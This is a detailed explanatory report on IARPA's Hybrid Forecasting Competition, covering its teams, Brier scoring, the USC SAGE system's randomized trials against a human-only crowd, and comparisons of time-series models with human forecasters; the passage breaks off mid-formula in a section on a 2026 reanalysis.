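# What the IARPA Hybrid Forecasting Competition found about combining human and machine forecasts

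## What the competition was and how it scored forecasts

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition (HFC) was a United States government research program on predicting world events. From 2017 to 2020 it paid teams of researchers to build "hybrid" forecasting systems, which use both people and statistical models to estimate the probability of future events, and compared those systems with a crowd of people working without models. The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), an agency within the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that funds high-risk research for the US intelligence agencies. Almost all the published results come from one competing team, led from the University of Southern California, reporting on its own system.

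### Origins, aims and teams

HFC grew out of Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), an earlier IARPA program on human judgment alone. In ACE's tournaments, which ran from 2011 to 2015, research groups collected forecasts from large crowds and looked for better ways to combine them. In *HFC Proposers' Day* (2016), the slides that introduced HFC to prospective bidders, HFC's manager, Goldstein, credited ACE's Good Judgment team, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, with beating benchmark forecasting methods by more than 50%. IARPA and other agencies had meanwhile funded automatic systems, including one that used more than 30,000 data feeds to issue daily forecasts of civil unrest in cities. Goldstein argued that forecasters generally used one approach or the other, and that few researchers had tested a combination on events that had not yet happened.

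The goal in the slides was to "substantially exceed" the accuracy of ACE's best methods over four years, with no numerical target. The closest benchmark was ACE's record, an average error score of about 0.15 on the Brier scale (explained below), which Goldstein equated with giving a probability of about 72% to events that later happened. The goal and benchmark were provisional, because the formal call for proposals superseded the slides later in 2016.

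Goldstein planned for 350 to 500 questions a year, over three times as many as in ACE, so that teams would have to ration human attention and leave a fair share of the work to machines. He ruled out bids that relied on a human crowd alone, on models alone or on simple averaging of forecasts.

IARPA (2017) announced the program on 18 August of that year. The fuller text in Intelligence Community News' *IARPA launches Hybrid Forecasting Competition* names three funded teams:

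- HRL Laboratories, a research company that Boeing and General Motors own jointly, worked with Harvard, Northeastern, the University of Houston and MIT. In HRL Laboratories' *HRL Researchers Receive IARPA Award for Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (2017), the company described a system called MATRICS, which would treat algorithms and people as peers in one crowd.
- Raytheon BBN Technologies, part of the defense contractor Raytheon, had a contract that Raytheon (2018) put at $14.5 million. Its system offered forecasters search tools and automatic alerts, and gave more weight to people with good records.
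- The University of Southern California (USC) worked with researchers at Stanford, Fordham, Barnard and the University of California, Irvine, among others. Its system was SAGE, short for Synergistic Anticipation of Geopolitical Events. SAGE showed many of its forecasters a chart of past data or a model's projection next to the question, and then merged their answers with the models' forecasts.

The MITRE Corporation, which runs research centers for the US government, worked with two forecasting companies, Good Judgment Inc. and Cultivate Labs, to test the systems.

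It is unclear what happened to the HRL team. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, the agency's summary of the finished program, lists only Raytheon BBN and USC as prime performers and does not explain HRL's absence. *Systems and Methods for Forecast Alerts with Programmable Human-Machine Hybrid Ensemble Learning* (Huber, Jammalamadaka and colleagues, 2020), a patent application published in October 2020, describes an HRL method that sorts a forecasting question by topic and picks out the models associated with that topic. The application does not date or explain any departure from the program.

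IARPA planned four years of work for HFC but reports in its summary of the program that research finished in May 2020, after nearly three years. In the same summary, IARPA claims a 10 percent gain in accuracy over the human-only baseline.

### The two seasons

The program held two randomized controlled trials, called RCT-A and RCT-B in its documents, and season 1 and season 2 in this report.

Season 1 opened on 7 March 2018 with volunteers. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, had hosted a warm-up round. According to its *HFC Challenge* page, IARPA had extended registration because of the volume of sign-ups and would admit a second group in mid-April. Of the 1,939 volunteers who joined SAGE and completed its opening questionnaires, 559 made forecasts.

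The organizers responded by adding paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who started on 2 May. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, by Beger and Ward (2018), the two SAGE members who built its automatic forecasting module, reports 39,140 forecasts from these workers and 7,816 from volunteers between 2 May and 2 August. The season had been designed around volunteers, but paid workers made about five in every six human forecasts during those three months, and they were less accurate on average.

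Accounts differ on when season 1 ended. Beger and Ward give 7 September 2018, but the same team later wrote that forecasting continued into November. This report uses the September date because Beger and Ward give an exact day and wrote within a few months of it.

The second season ran from April to November 2019, although IARPA had promised it for fall 2018 in *About the Hybrid Forecasting Competition*, a sign-up notice from June 2018. The main source on the season is *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023), a report by the SAGE team. This time all the forecasters came from Mechanical Turk. Of these, 547 worked with SAGE, and another 538 from the same recruitment pool formed the control group. The control group used a separate platform, which the evaluators ran, and saw no data charts or model forecasts.

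Participants earned $20 for each weekly session, in which they had to make at least five forecasts. Where possible, three of the five had to be updates of earlier forecasts. Additional forecasts earned no extra pay, though regular participants could win prizes of $50, $100 or $200 for accuracy. Benjamin and colleagues note that this scheme prioritized keeping people in the study over rewarding accuracy, and that a different balance would probably have changed the quality of the human forecasts.

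| | Season 1 | Season 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | March–September 2018 | April–November 2019 |
| Forecasters | Volunteers, then also paid workers | Paid workers |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| with two possible answers | 88 | 205 |
| with three to five ordered answers | 85 | 154 |
| with three to five unordered answers | 15 | 39 |
| Average time open | 68 days | 87 days |
| Share with a matching data series | about one third | about 45% |

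### The questions and the rules for models

Each forecasting question, which the program called an "individual forecasting problem" (IFP), had two to five possible answers, a closing date and a stated source for determining the correct answer. Forecasters divided 100% probability among the answers and could revise their forecasts as often as they liked until the question closed.

For one question in season 2, forecasters estimated the price of gasoline in the Nairobi market in November 2019. The question opened on 4 September, closed on 29 November and depended on price data from the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which monitors food insecurity around the world. In season 1, forecasters estimated the number of deaths caused by the Nigerian armed group Boko Haram that the Council on Foreign Relations would report for June 2018, and the price of a barrel of Brent crude oil on 31 May.

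Other questions were about single events, such as elections and the resignations of national leaders. A public prize contest for combining crowd forecasts had similar questions. ODNI's *IARPA Announces the Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge to Improve Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2018) announced the contest two months before season 1. HeroX, the website that hosted it, gave two sample questions: whether the World Health Organization would confirm more than ten cases of Marburg virus in 2018, and whether South Korea would bring a trade dispute against the United States over solar panels.

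Time-series models such as ARIMA project a long series of past values forward from its recent movements, so they suited questions about gasoline prices but not questions about resignations. About 45% of the questions in season 2 clearly matched a series of this kind. For the rest, SAGE tried other tools, including custom models for elections and leaders' departures, and methods based on how similar past questions had turned out. According to Benjamin and colleagues, these either covered very few questions or forecast poorly. Comparisons of "models" with people in the SAGE papers therefore involve time-series models on the questions that had suitable data.

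IARPA required the models to run without human help. Teams could fix bugs, but they could not choose data or a model by hand for a particular question, or tune a model's settings to it. The restriction did not apply to participants. Beger and Ward explain that a forecaster who knew how to build a statistical model could use one.

SAGE's module compared the wording of a new question with a set of templates. If it found a match, it fetched the relevant data and converted them into the quantity the question was about, for example by adding up individual attacks into monthly totals. It then selected and fitted an ARIMA model, worked out how far ahead to forecast, and turned the projection into a probability for each answer. An error at any step could affect the forecast, and Beger and Ward report that bugs early in season 1 led to missing or bad forecasts.

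New data sources made the task harder. During season 2, the organizers sometimes introduced a source only a couple of hours before the questions that relied on it went live. Nobody could build a specialized model in that time, and the SAGE team found that simple general-purpose models tended to do better than complex ones. Benjamin and colleagues caution that the results might not carry over to a stable setting where analysts have time to tune a model to one subject.

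Each team could enter up to 100 parallel versions of its combined forecast, called submission slots, of which 40 were official and 60 experimental. Ten of the official slots were locked, so a team could not change the method once it was running. The other 30 allowed changes to the main settings. Teams had to submit one forecast per question per day in every slot until the question was settled. This let a team test many ideas at once, and also pick out the best-performing slot afterwards.

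Records from SAGE and the control group are available to other researchers on the Harvard Dataverse, a public data archive. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a study of one strategy for combining human and machine judgments, uses the competition's forecasts.

### Brier scores

The program measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. If f is the probability given to an answer, and o is 1 for the answer that came true and 0 for every other, then

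Brier score = sum over all answers of (f − o)²

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a forecaster gives 70% to the one that comes true. The score is (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. A forecaster who says 50% scores 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. Scores range from 0 for certainty in the right answer to 2 for certainty in the wrong one, so lower is better. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, so putting 90% on the true answer scores 0.02, while putting 90% on the false one scores 1.62.

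The Brier score also rewards forecasters for reporting what they really believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. If she exaggerates to 100%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.60, which is worse. No report gives her a better expected score than her real belief, and statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule.

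The ordinary formula doesn't account for how close a forecast was when the answers have a natural order, as price ranges do. Suppose the possible ranges are low, middle and high, and the price turns out to be high. A forecaster who gave 75% to middle and 25% to high was closer than one who gave 75% to low and 25% to high, but both score 0.75² + 0.75² = 1.125.

For questions with ordered answers, the program used an ordered version of the Brier score. As Beger and Ward describe it, the calculation splits the list of answers in two at every possible point. With three answers, the splits are low against middle-or-high and low-or-middle against high. For each split, it adds up the forecaster's probabilities on each side and computes an ordinary two-way Brier score. The final score is the average of these scores.

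| Forecast (low, middle, high) | Ordinary score | First cut | Second cut | Ordered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.75, 0.25 | 1.125 | 0 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |
| 0.75, 0, 0.25 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

The first forecaster put all her probability on the correct side of the first cut, so her penalty is now half that of the other forecaster, who missed by more.

The two versions score an uninformed forecast differently. A forecast that gives three answers equal probability always scores 0.667 on the ordinary measure. On the ordered measure, it scores 0.556 if the outcome falls in the low or high range and 0.222 if it falls in the middle one. An average over many questions therefore depends partly on the mix of question types. Scores can be compared safely only between forecasts of the same questions, so a figure from HFC cannot be compared directly with ACE's 0.15.

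Since forecasts changed from day to day, the main measure was the mean daily Brier score, the average over all the days a question was open. If a two-way question is open for ten days, and a team gives the correct answer a 50% chance for the first five and 90% for the last five, its mean daily score is 0.26. Averaging over days gives credit for being right early, when forecasting is usually harder. If a slot missed a day, the evaluators carried its last forecast forward. If it never forecast a question, they gave it the score for a forecast that assigned every answer the same probability.

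Benjamin and colleagues scored individuals in much the same way, with two adjustments. People often joined a question late, so the researchers filled in the days before a person's first forecast with the median score of that person's experimental group. People also chose their own questions, and some were easy, so the researchers rescaled the scores on each question to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On this scale, a negative score is better than the average forecaster's score on the same question.

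## Randomized trials of hybrid forecasting against a human-only crowd

### The main result of season 2

In season 2, SAGE's forecasts were about 10% more accurate than the control group's. Benjamin and colleagues compare the best of SAGE's 40 official submission slots with the best of the control group's across all 398 questions. SAGE's best slot had a Brier score of 0.3065, and the best control method had a score of 0.3398. In the experimental slots, the best scores were 0.3052 for SAGE and 0.3325 for the control group, a gap of about 8%.

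On a question with two possible answers, a forecaster who always gave the correct answer a probability of about 59% would score 0.3398, and one who always gave it about 61% would score 0.3065. Benjamin and colleagues report the difference as a Cohen's d of 0.126, or about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. They don't report a significance test for it.

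IARPA's claim of a "10 percent increase in accuracy over baseline" probably refers to this result, because the gap between the two official scores is 0.0333, or 9.8% of the control score. But IARPA doesn't name the team, season or baseline behind its figure.

### Where the lead came from

Benjamin and colleagues reran the season's forecasts through different versions of their system, SAGE, to see how much each part had contributed. They started with the best control method and added one part at a time.

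| Forecasts included | Improvement over best control method | Share of the full gap |
|---|---|---|
| Control forecasters, combined with SAGE's aggregation method | 0.010 | about 31% |
| Control and SAGE forecasters, combined the same way | 0.032 | about 97% |
| Control and SAGE forecasters plus model forecasts | 0.0333 | 100% |

About a third of the lead therefore comes from SAGE's way of combining forecasts, which pushed them less toward 0% or 100% than the alternatives did. About two thirds comes from adding SAGE's own forecasters, and about 3% comes from adding the models at the end.

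The 3% attributed to the models may understate their contribution, because Benjamin and colleagues added them last and don't report the result of adding them earlier. When two sources contain overlapping information, most of the improvement is attributed to whichever is added first. Suppose that adding either SAGE's forecasters or the models alone would improve the score by 0.020, and that adding both would improve it by 0.022. Whichever was added second would appear to contribute only 0.002.

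Of SAGE's 547 forecasters, 357 were also in groups that could see a model's projection, when one was available, before making their own forecasts. Any benefit they got from the projections counts in the table as a contribution from people.

Another problem with the middle step is that it roughly doubled the size of the crowd. The control group had 538 people, who made about 80,000 forecasts. SAGE's winning slot used those forecasts as well as its own participants', for a total of 1,085 people and about 153,000 forecasts. Larger crowds tend to produce better averages because individual errors cancel out, so some of the improvement may have come from crowd size alone. The published breakdown has no step in which SAGE's forecasters replace the control group instead of joining it, which would have separated the effect of crowd size from that of SAGE's forecasters.

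Benjamin and colleagues conclude that including models, both on the forecasters' screens and in the aggregation, was "key to improving accuracy". The breakdown fits that conclusion only if the model forecasts on the screen caused much of the middle step, and we can't tell from the breakdown whether they did.

A separate, more direct analysis covers only the questions for which SAGE had its strongest model, an ensemble of ARIMA and two other time-series methods. The combined forecasts of crowds who could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than those of crowds who could not. Adding model forecasts during aggregation improved scores by another 2% to 3%. Neither effect was statistically significant on its own. Benjamin and colleagues don't state how many people were in each crowd, which matters because the groups with access to models were larger in total.

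These percentages apply to fewer than half of the season's questions. If showing people model forecasts made no difference on the rest, a 6% gain on 45% of the questions would be roughly 3% overall.

### Charts and model forecasts in season 2

The SAGE team also ran an experiment on individual forecasters. They randomly assigned their 547 participants to three groups:

- The 190 people in the charts group saw a chart of past values and relevant news articles.
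- The 158 people in the model group saw the same material plus a forecast from an ARIMA model.
- The 199 people in the adjustable-model group could also change the type of model and the range of data it used, or set the center and spread of the forecast themselves.

The adjustable version was a response to earlier research on "algorithm aversion", the tendency to prefer advice from people to identical advice from a machine. Some of that research found that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can modify it.

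Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the 398 questions. The table gives standardized Brier scores over all questions. A score of 0 is average, and negative scores are better.

| Group | Mean | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
| Adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

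The control group had the best mean and median scores, although its members had neither charts nor models. But at the 25th percentile, the score that separates the best quarter from the rest, both groups with access to models beat the control group, and the group with the fixed model did best. The gap was widest on questions that had charts, where skilled forecasters who saw model forecasts scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 for the control group. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones.

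This reading is plausible because skilled forecasters may be better at judging when to trust a model. But if "skilled" means the best quarter of the results, as the table suggests, the researchers did not identify these forecasters in advance. A group with more varied scores will usually have a better 25th percentile even if its average is no better, and the model group's scores were the most varied of the four (a standard deviation of 1.143, against 0.958 for the control group). The model forecasts may have made good forecasts better and bad ones worse for reasons other than the forecasters' skill.

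The control group is also a weak comparison for this purpose. Its members used a separate website, so a difference between them and a SAGE group could come from the design of the site. Comparisons among the three SAGE groups don't have this problem. In those, the model group did better than the charts group, slightly on average and more clearly at the 25th percentile.

Letting people adjust the model did not help. The adjustable-model group had the best mean score of the three SAGE groups over all questions, but it did not do well on questions with charts, the only ones where its extra tools could have made a difference. Benjamin and colleagues found that its members rarely used those tools.

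### Charts and model forecasts in season 1

The first season's design was cleaner in principle. SAGE had its own comparison group, group A, which used a basic version of the same site. Group B also saw charts, and group C saw charts and model forecasts. Comparing A with B would measure the effect of the charts, and comparing B with C the effect of adding model forecasts.

The late arrival of paid workers upset this plan. The organizers put them in groups A and C but not in B, so the charts-only group consisted entirely of volunteers, who were more accurate on average than the paid workers. A simple comparison of the groups would have mixed the effect of charts with the difference between volunteers and paid workers.

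Beger and Ward tried to separate the two with a regression on 46,956 human forecasts of 156 questions. For each forecast, they recorded whether the person was a volunteer and whether a chart or model forecast was on the screen. Seeing a chart slightly improved accuracy, and seeing a model forecast slightly worsened it. Both effects held when they allowed for differences in question difficulty. All the factors together explained about 1% of the variation in scores.

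Their average scores for each group suggest that even these small effects may not be real:

| Forecasters | Questions without a data series | Questions with a chart and a model forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, group A (neither) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Volunteers, group B (charts) | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers, group C (charts and models) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Paid workers, group A (neither) | 0.45 | 0.39 |
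| Paid workers, group C (charts and models) | 0.45 | 0.38 |

On questions without a data series, nobody saw a chart or a model forecast. Group B's volunteers still beat group A's by 0.05 on these questions, the same as their lead on questions where they saw charts. Group C's volunteers did 0.07 worse than group A's on questions without a model forecast and 0.04 worse on questions with one. Among paid workers, the groups scored almost the same on both kinds of question.

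The regression had no term for a person's group, so it could have attributed group B's general lead to charts. Since everyone who saw a model forecast also saw a chart, overestimating the benefit of charts would make models look harmful. The averages are also limited, because people chose which questions to answer and group A's volunteers made only about 800 forecasts in the period.

Beger and Ward noticed group B's lead but could not explain it. They considered whether seeing charts might teach people to think about past rates, which would also help on questions without charts. But group C saw the same charts and showed no such benefit, and group B's least active members did as well as its most active ones on questions without charts.

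They also tested whether group C did poorly because the model forecasts were poor. If so, its members should have done well when the models were good. On the ten questions where the model outperformed every human group, its average score was 55% better than the average across groups. Group B's volunteers did 4% better than that average. Group C's volunteers, who could see the model's forecasts, did 24% worse, so they apparently made little use of them.

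Software bugs complicate all these results. Some charts showed wrong or outdated figures, and Beger and Ward could not fully reconstruct what each person had seen. For example, on a question about Iraq's oil production in May 2018, SAGE's chart used a substitute data source that pointed to the wrong answer. Both groups saw this chart, but group C's volunteers scored 0.45 on the question and group B's scored 0.07. Group B made only five forecasts, so the difference could easily be chance.

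### How much weight people gave to model forecasts

Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, estimated how far people moved toward the model. They studied unpaid volunteers on SAGE in 2018 and compared those who saw only a chart with those who saw a chart and an ARIMA forecast. They assumed that each person in the second group combined two numbers:

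final forecast = α × own belief + (1 − α) × model forecast

Here α is the weight a person puts on their own belief, where 1 means ignoring the model and 0 means copying it. If someone believes an event has a 60% chance, the model gives 80%, and α is 0.86, the final forecast is 0.86 × 60% + 0.14 × 80% = 62.8%.

Nobody recorded what people believed before they saw the model's forecast, so Abeliuk and colleagues used the chart-only group as a substitute. For each question and time period, they assumed that the other group's initial beliefs had the same average and spread as the chart-only group's forecasts. They then found the value of α that best explained the forecasts of people who had seen the model's forecast. If people give weight to the same number, their forecasts should move toward it and closer together, and the method uses both changes.

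The average α was 0.86, so people gave the model about 14% of the weight. As a rough check, Abeliuk and colleagues report that the variance of forecasts fell from 0.073 to 0.052. Under their formula, variance should be multiplied by α², which implies an α of about 0.84. (Their notation labels the larger figure as the variance for people who saw the model, but this contradicts their description and is probably a slip.)

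The more accurate half of forecasters gave models about 15% of the weight, and the less accurate half about 7%. The researchers measured accuracy on 126 other questions that had no charts or models, so they did not identify skilled forecasters from the same results they were studying. The more accurate half also relied on the model more when it was outperforming most people. For the less accurate half, this adjustment was about a third as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. These results support the view from season 2 that skilled forecasters benefit more from models.

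People also gave a model about six percentage points more weight when it supported their existing view. This confirmation bias was stronger among less accurate forecasters. In simulations, it did little harm when the model was good, because when a good model and a person agree, both are usually right, but it did more harm when the model was poor.

Abeliuk and colleagues don't treat the 14% weight that forecasters gave the models as simply a mistake, because the models in their study did not reliably beat people. When the researchers simulated greater trust in the models on every question, losses on questions with poor models offset the gains on questions with good ones. They suggest telling forecasters how well a model is likely to do on each question, so that people can trust it selectively.

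Distrust of the model and confidence in one's own view both push α toward 1, so the method can't separate them. α also describes a group's average behavior, so a value of 0.86 could mean that everyone moved a little toward the model's forecast or that a few people copied it and most ignored it.

### The training experiment

In season 2, the SAGE team tested whether a course could improve people's forecasts. They randomly assigned participants either to take the course, which lasted about 30 minutes, or to read popular articles about forecasting that contained no practical tips. The course used a cartoon story to teach probability, briefly explain how each model worked, and warn against trusting models too little or too much. Participants took it once, in their second active week, and could return to it later.

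Benjamin and colleagues report that trained forecasters were more accurate afterwards, with a Cohen's d of 0.56. They checked that the trained group was not already better before the course. People who saw an animated version were also more accurate than those who saw a static one, and made slightly more forecasts per question.

This is the largest effect in the published trials, but it can't be compared directly with the 0.126 for SAGE's overall lead, because it compares individuals rather than combined forecasts, in which many individual errors have already canceled out. The experiment also doesn't show whether people learned to use models better, since the course taught general probability alongside advice on models, and earlier tournaments had found that training in probability improves forecasts. Some of the contribution from SAGE's forecasters in the breakdown above may therefore come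 from training.

### Selecting the best slot, and the missing results

The main result compares SAGE's best slot with the control group's best slot, which the researchers could identify only after the season ended. The best of dozens of slots usually owes its score partly to luck, so that score overstates how well the same method would do in another season. Both sides benefited from this, which reduces the problem but may not remove it. If SAGE's slots differed from one another more than the control group's did, SAGE had more chances of a lucky result. Comparing the average score of all slots on each side, or the scores of methods chosen in advance, would have been fairer, but Benjamin and colleagues report neither.

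The other way to check the result would be to look at the other teams' scores, but these do not appear to be public. *It's Not Magic, It's Science* (Mesch, 2020), a USC news article, reports that SAGE beat "two competing systems" on more than 400 questions in 2019. The article names USC and Raytheon BBN as the program's finalists but does not identify the two systems or give scores. One of the systems may have been the control group's platform.

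HRL's researchers described their system in a conference paper, *MATRICS* (Huber, Stepp and colleagues, 2019). IARPA's summary of the program gives no accuracy figure for that system or for BBN's, and MITRE, which helped run the evaluation, does not appear to have published a comparison of the teams. It is therefore unclear whether any hybrid system other than SAGE beat the control group.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* uses the competition's data to test a method different from SAGE's, in which a second person breaks the tie when a person and a model disagree. It doesn't retest SAGE's lead over the control group either.

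## Side-by-side scoring of models and people by type of question

SAGE's models also produced their own forecasts, which the team could score against people's forecasts of the same questions. These comparisons are not randomized, but they test the models more directly than the trials did because the results do not depend on whether people followed the models' forecasts.

### From question text to probabilities

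After SAGE's software fitted a model to the data for a question, it had to turn the model's projection into a probability for each answer. In *SAGE*, Morstatter, Galstyan and colleagues (2019) give the example of a question about the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 11 January 2019. The possible answers were less than 20,550, between 20,550 and 21,750, and more than 21,750.

A time-series model projects a central value with a spread around it, usually in the shape of a bell curve. Its forecast for ranges like these is the share of the curve that falls in each one. If the curve centers on 20,850 and has a standard deviation of 600, the forecast is about 31% for below 20,550, 62% for the middle range and 7% for above 21,750.

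A model's curve gets wider the further ahead it projects. In a random walk, where each value equals the last one plus a random step, forecasting four times as far ahead doubles the standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 1,200, the Nikkei forecast becomes 40%, 37% and 23%. Out-of-date figures therefore make even a sound model's forecast vaguer, because the model has to project over a longer period.

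SAGE began with an automatic ARIMA model, which predicts from recent values and recent errors and sets how many of each to use. The team eventually tried 28 models. The best was PHE2, a plain average of the ARIMA forecast and one from exponential smoothing, which gives the most weight to the latest values. Benjamin and colleagues report that PHE2 did slightly better than M4-Meta, which had come second in a large contest for time-series methods, and clearly better than a neural network and a custom-built regression model.

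Complex models have more settings to estimate, and SAGE had little data for estimating them. Few questions closed in the first months, and scores varied so much between questions that the team could not reliably rank its models until late in the season. New data sources also arrived late, which hurt models tuned to earlier series. Averaging two simple models cancels some of their errors. PHE2 took less computing power to run than the complex models and was less likely to break.

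The same noise affects PHE2's ranking. The team picked PHE2 from 28 candidates after seeing their scores, so its narrow lead over M4-Meta could be luck.

### Models against people in season 2

Benjamin and colleagues compared models and people on the 153 questions for which every model had a forecast. The ARIMA model and PHE2 both beat the average human forecast. Both scored slightly worse than the best method of combining forecasts from the charts group, whose members saw past data but no model forecasts.

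The first of these results is hard to interpret because Benjamin and colleagues describe the human benchmark once as "a simple average of human forecasts" and once as "average human performance". The average of a crowd's forecasts usually scores better than a typical member, so the models may have beaten the crowd's average forecast or only a typical forecaster.

The models did worse partly because of a few very bad forecasts, some of which came from faulty data. A model that gives 95% to the wrong answer on a question with two possible answers scores 1.805, which can cancel a small lead gained over dozens of other questions.

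Models and people also tended to fail on different questions. Across the 153 questions, the correlation between PHE2's scores and those of the best human aggregate was only 0.3. A correlation of 1 would mean that they did well and badly on exactly the same questions.

Combining crowd and model forecasts is useful because they differ. Suppose an event happens after the crowd gave it 90% and the model gave it 30%. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.98, with a mean of 0.50. The average of their forecasts, 60%, scores 0.32. This is better than the mean score because the Brier score squares errors, which penalizes large ones disproportionately. On a two-way question, the gain over the mean score is half the squared difference between the forecasts, here 0.6² / 2 = 0.18, so averaging gains nothing when the forecasts agree.

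The crowd alone would have scored better than the average on this question, so averaging helps only if nobody knows in advance which source to trust. If the model gives 90% on the next question and the crowd gives 30%, each source has a mean score of 0.50 over the two questions, while the averaged forecast scores 0.32 on each.

A correlation of 0.3 may make the models look more useful than they were. A broken data feed makes a model fail where people succeed, which lowers the correlation without adding any information. Adding models improved the combined forecast by only 2% to 3% on questions with suitable data.

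### Did models win where data were plentiful?

Beger and Ward broke down the scores on 49 Season 1 questions by data source, which allows a partial test of whether models do best when they have a long record to learn from. The conflict questions used Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED), a project that records political violence and protests. The scores are averages of individual forecasts, not combined ones, and the best in each row is in bold.

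| Subject or source | Questions | Model | Paid workers | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict counts, three or five options | 4 | **0.371** | 0.554 | 0.790 |
| Boko Haram killings | 2 | **0.355** | 0.504 | 0.648 |
| Hacking incidents | 2 | **0.231** | 0.321 | 0.517 |
| International Monetary Fund data | 1 | **0.222** | 0.252 | 0.325 |
| Share prices | 4 | **0.204** | **0.204** | 0.223 |
| Conflict counts, two options | 7 | 0.611 | 0.533 | **0.396** |
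| OECD data, such as interest rates | 7 | 0.430 | 0.534 | **0.356** |
| Oil production | 5 | 0.283 | 0.222 | **0.209** |
| US energy agency data, such as oil prices | 5 | 0.184 | 0.204 | **0.145** |
| Food price index | 3 | 0.386 | 0.220 | **0.121** |
| Gold price | 3 | 0.184 | 0.274 | **0.171** |
| Financial series from the US Federal Reserve's FRED database | 2 | 0.580 | 0.488 | **0.290** |
| Earthquakes | 2 | 0.285 | 0.207 | **0.199** |
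| Other | 2 | 0.416 | 0.574 | **0.188** |

Volunteers had the best average for sources that covered 36 of the 49 questions. Over all 49, the model averaged 0.39, paid workers about 0.38 and volunteers about 0.28. Beger and Ward conclude that the model slightly outperformed the paid workers, though it had no lead on the questions that both answered. Their conclusion seems to rest on the workers' average of 0.43 across all questions, including the many that the model could not attempt.

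The model did not lead on gold prices or interest rates, even though both have long records, so the amount of data doesn't explain the pattern. A model probably has little to add on market prices because the best simple forecast is usually close to today's price, which anyone can look up.

The model's clearest leads were on questions about Boko Haram killings, hacking incidents, and conflict counts with more than two answer options. For all three, someone has to add up records of individual events before there is a series to project. Beger and Ward suggest that many forecasters could not do this themselves. That can explain only part of the model's lead, because about 88% of the volunteers' forecasts on the 49 questions came from groups that saw a chart of the data.

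The volunteers also did very badly on some of these questions, scoring 0.790 on the conflict counts and 0.648 on Boko Haram killings. On a question with five ordered answers, a forecaster who gave every answer 20% would score between 0.20 and 0.60, depending on the outcome, and 0.40 on average if all outcomes were equally common. Both of the volunteers' scores are worse than the 0.60 that equal probabilities would get at worst. The model's scores, 0.371 and 0.355, are not far from the 0.40 average. The model may have scored better mainly because its forecasts were less confident than those of volunteers who were wrong.

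On conflict questions with two options, the model scored 0.611, worse than the 0.50 that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored. Beger and Ward suspect the problem was the step that converted projections into probabilities. This is plausible, since the model had one of its best results on questions from the same data source that had more options. When the options are several ordered ranges, a slightly misplaced projection often lands in a neighboring range, which worsens the score only slightly, but with two options it can put most of the probability on the wrong answer.

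The software also had worse information than people did. Some sources were difficult to download automatically, so the model had to project from old figures while a person could look up new ones. The misleading chart of Iraq's oil production relied on a substitute source because OPEC, the oil exporters' group, published its figures in monthly PDF reports that the software could not easily read. Even with correct monthly data, the model might produce only one or two distinct forecasts for a question that was open for a month or two, while people could follow the news every day.

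Most sources had two to seven questions, so any of these differences could be due to chance. Beger and Ward said so and asked for a test in later trials.

Season 2 did not confirm the pattern. Benjamin and colleagues looked at many features of the questions and their data, but found none that clearly predicted whether the model or the human aggregate would do better. Near the end of the season, they trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict this from all the features together. They scored it by the area under the curve (AUC) on questions it had not been trained on.

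If the model beat the human aggregate on one question but not on another, the AUC is the chance that the random forest rates the first as more promising for the model. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The random forest scored 0.60 on this task and 0.69 on the easier task of identifying model forecasts clearly worse than equal probabilities. Benjamin and colleagues thought this might have been enough to filter out some bad forecasts if the competition had continued.

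The SAGE team blamed poor data for most of the bad model forecasts in season 2. The OECD and OPEC revised past values when they released new ones, which could change the historical data behind a forecast. Technical faults in SAGE's own data platform corrupted counts built from ACLED records, one of the model's strongest areas in season 1. To find such errors, the team usually had to rebuild a series by hand from its source. It had tried to cover as many questions as possible, and concluded that it should have covered fewer and checked the data more carefully.

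### Elections, resignations and other rare events

More than half of the questions in season 2 had no clearly matching series. Morstatter and colleagues give the example of whether Pakistan would carry out or suffer an acknowledged national military attack before 1 February 2019. For questions like this, SAGE translated the event into a standard code and searched for similar cases in ICEWS, a database of political events drawn from news reports. It then showed forecasters a heatmap of how often such events had happened.

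A heatmap gives people a base rate, not a forecast. The team excluded SAGE's few custom models for such events from its main comparison of models and people.

HFC therefore did not fairly test models against people on rare political events. One team, working under rules that banned manual tuning, did not build a good general model for these events, so the results don't show how people would have compared with one.

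### A 2026 reanalysis that favors the model

A later study of the season 2 data, *The hybrid confirmation tree*, seems to contradict the finding that the best human aggregate slightly beat PHE2. Berger and colleagues (a different group from Beger and Ward) tested their tie-break rule on yes/no decisions. If one person and a model agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

The natural comparison is a majority vote in which a third person is consulted only if the first two disagree. If p is the chance that a person is right, m is the chance that the model is right, and all errors are independent, then

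accuracy of the rule = p² + 2p(1 − p)m

accuracy of the majority vote = p² + 2p(1 − p)p

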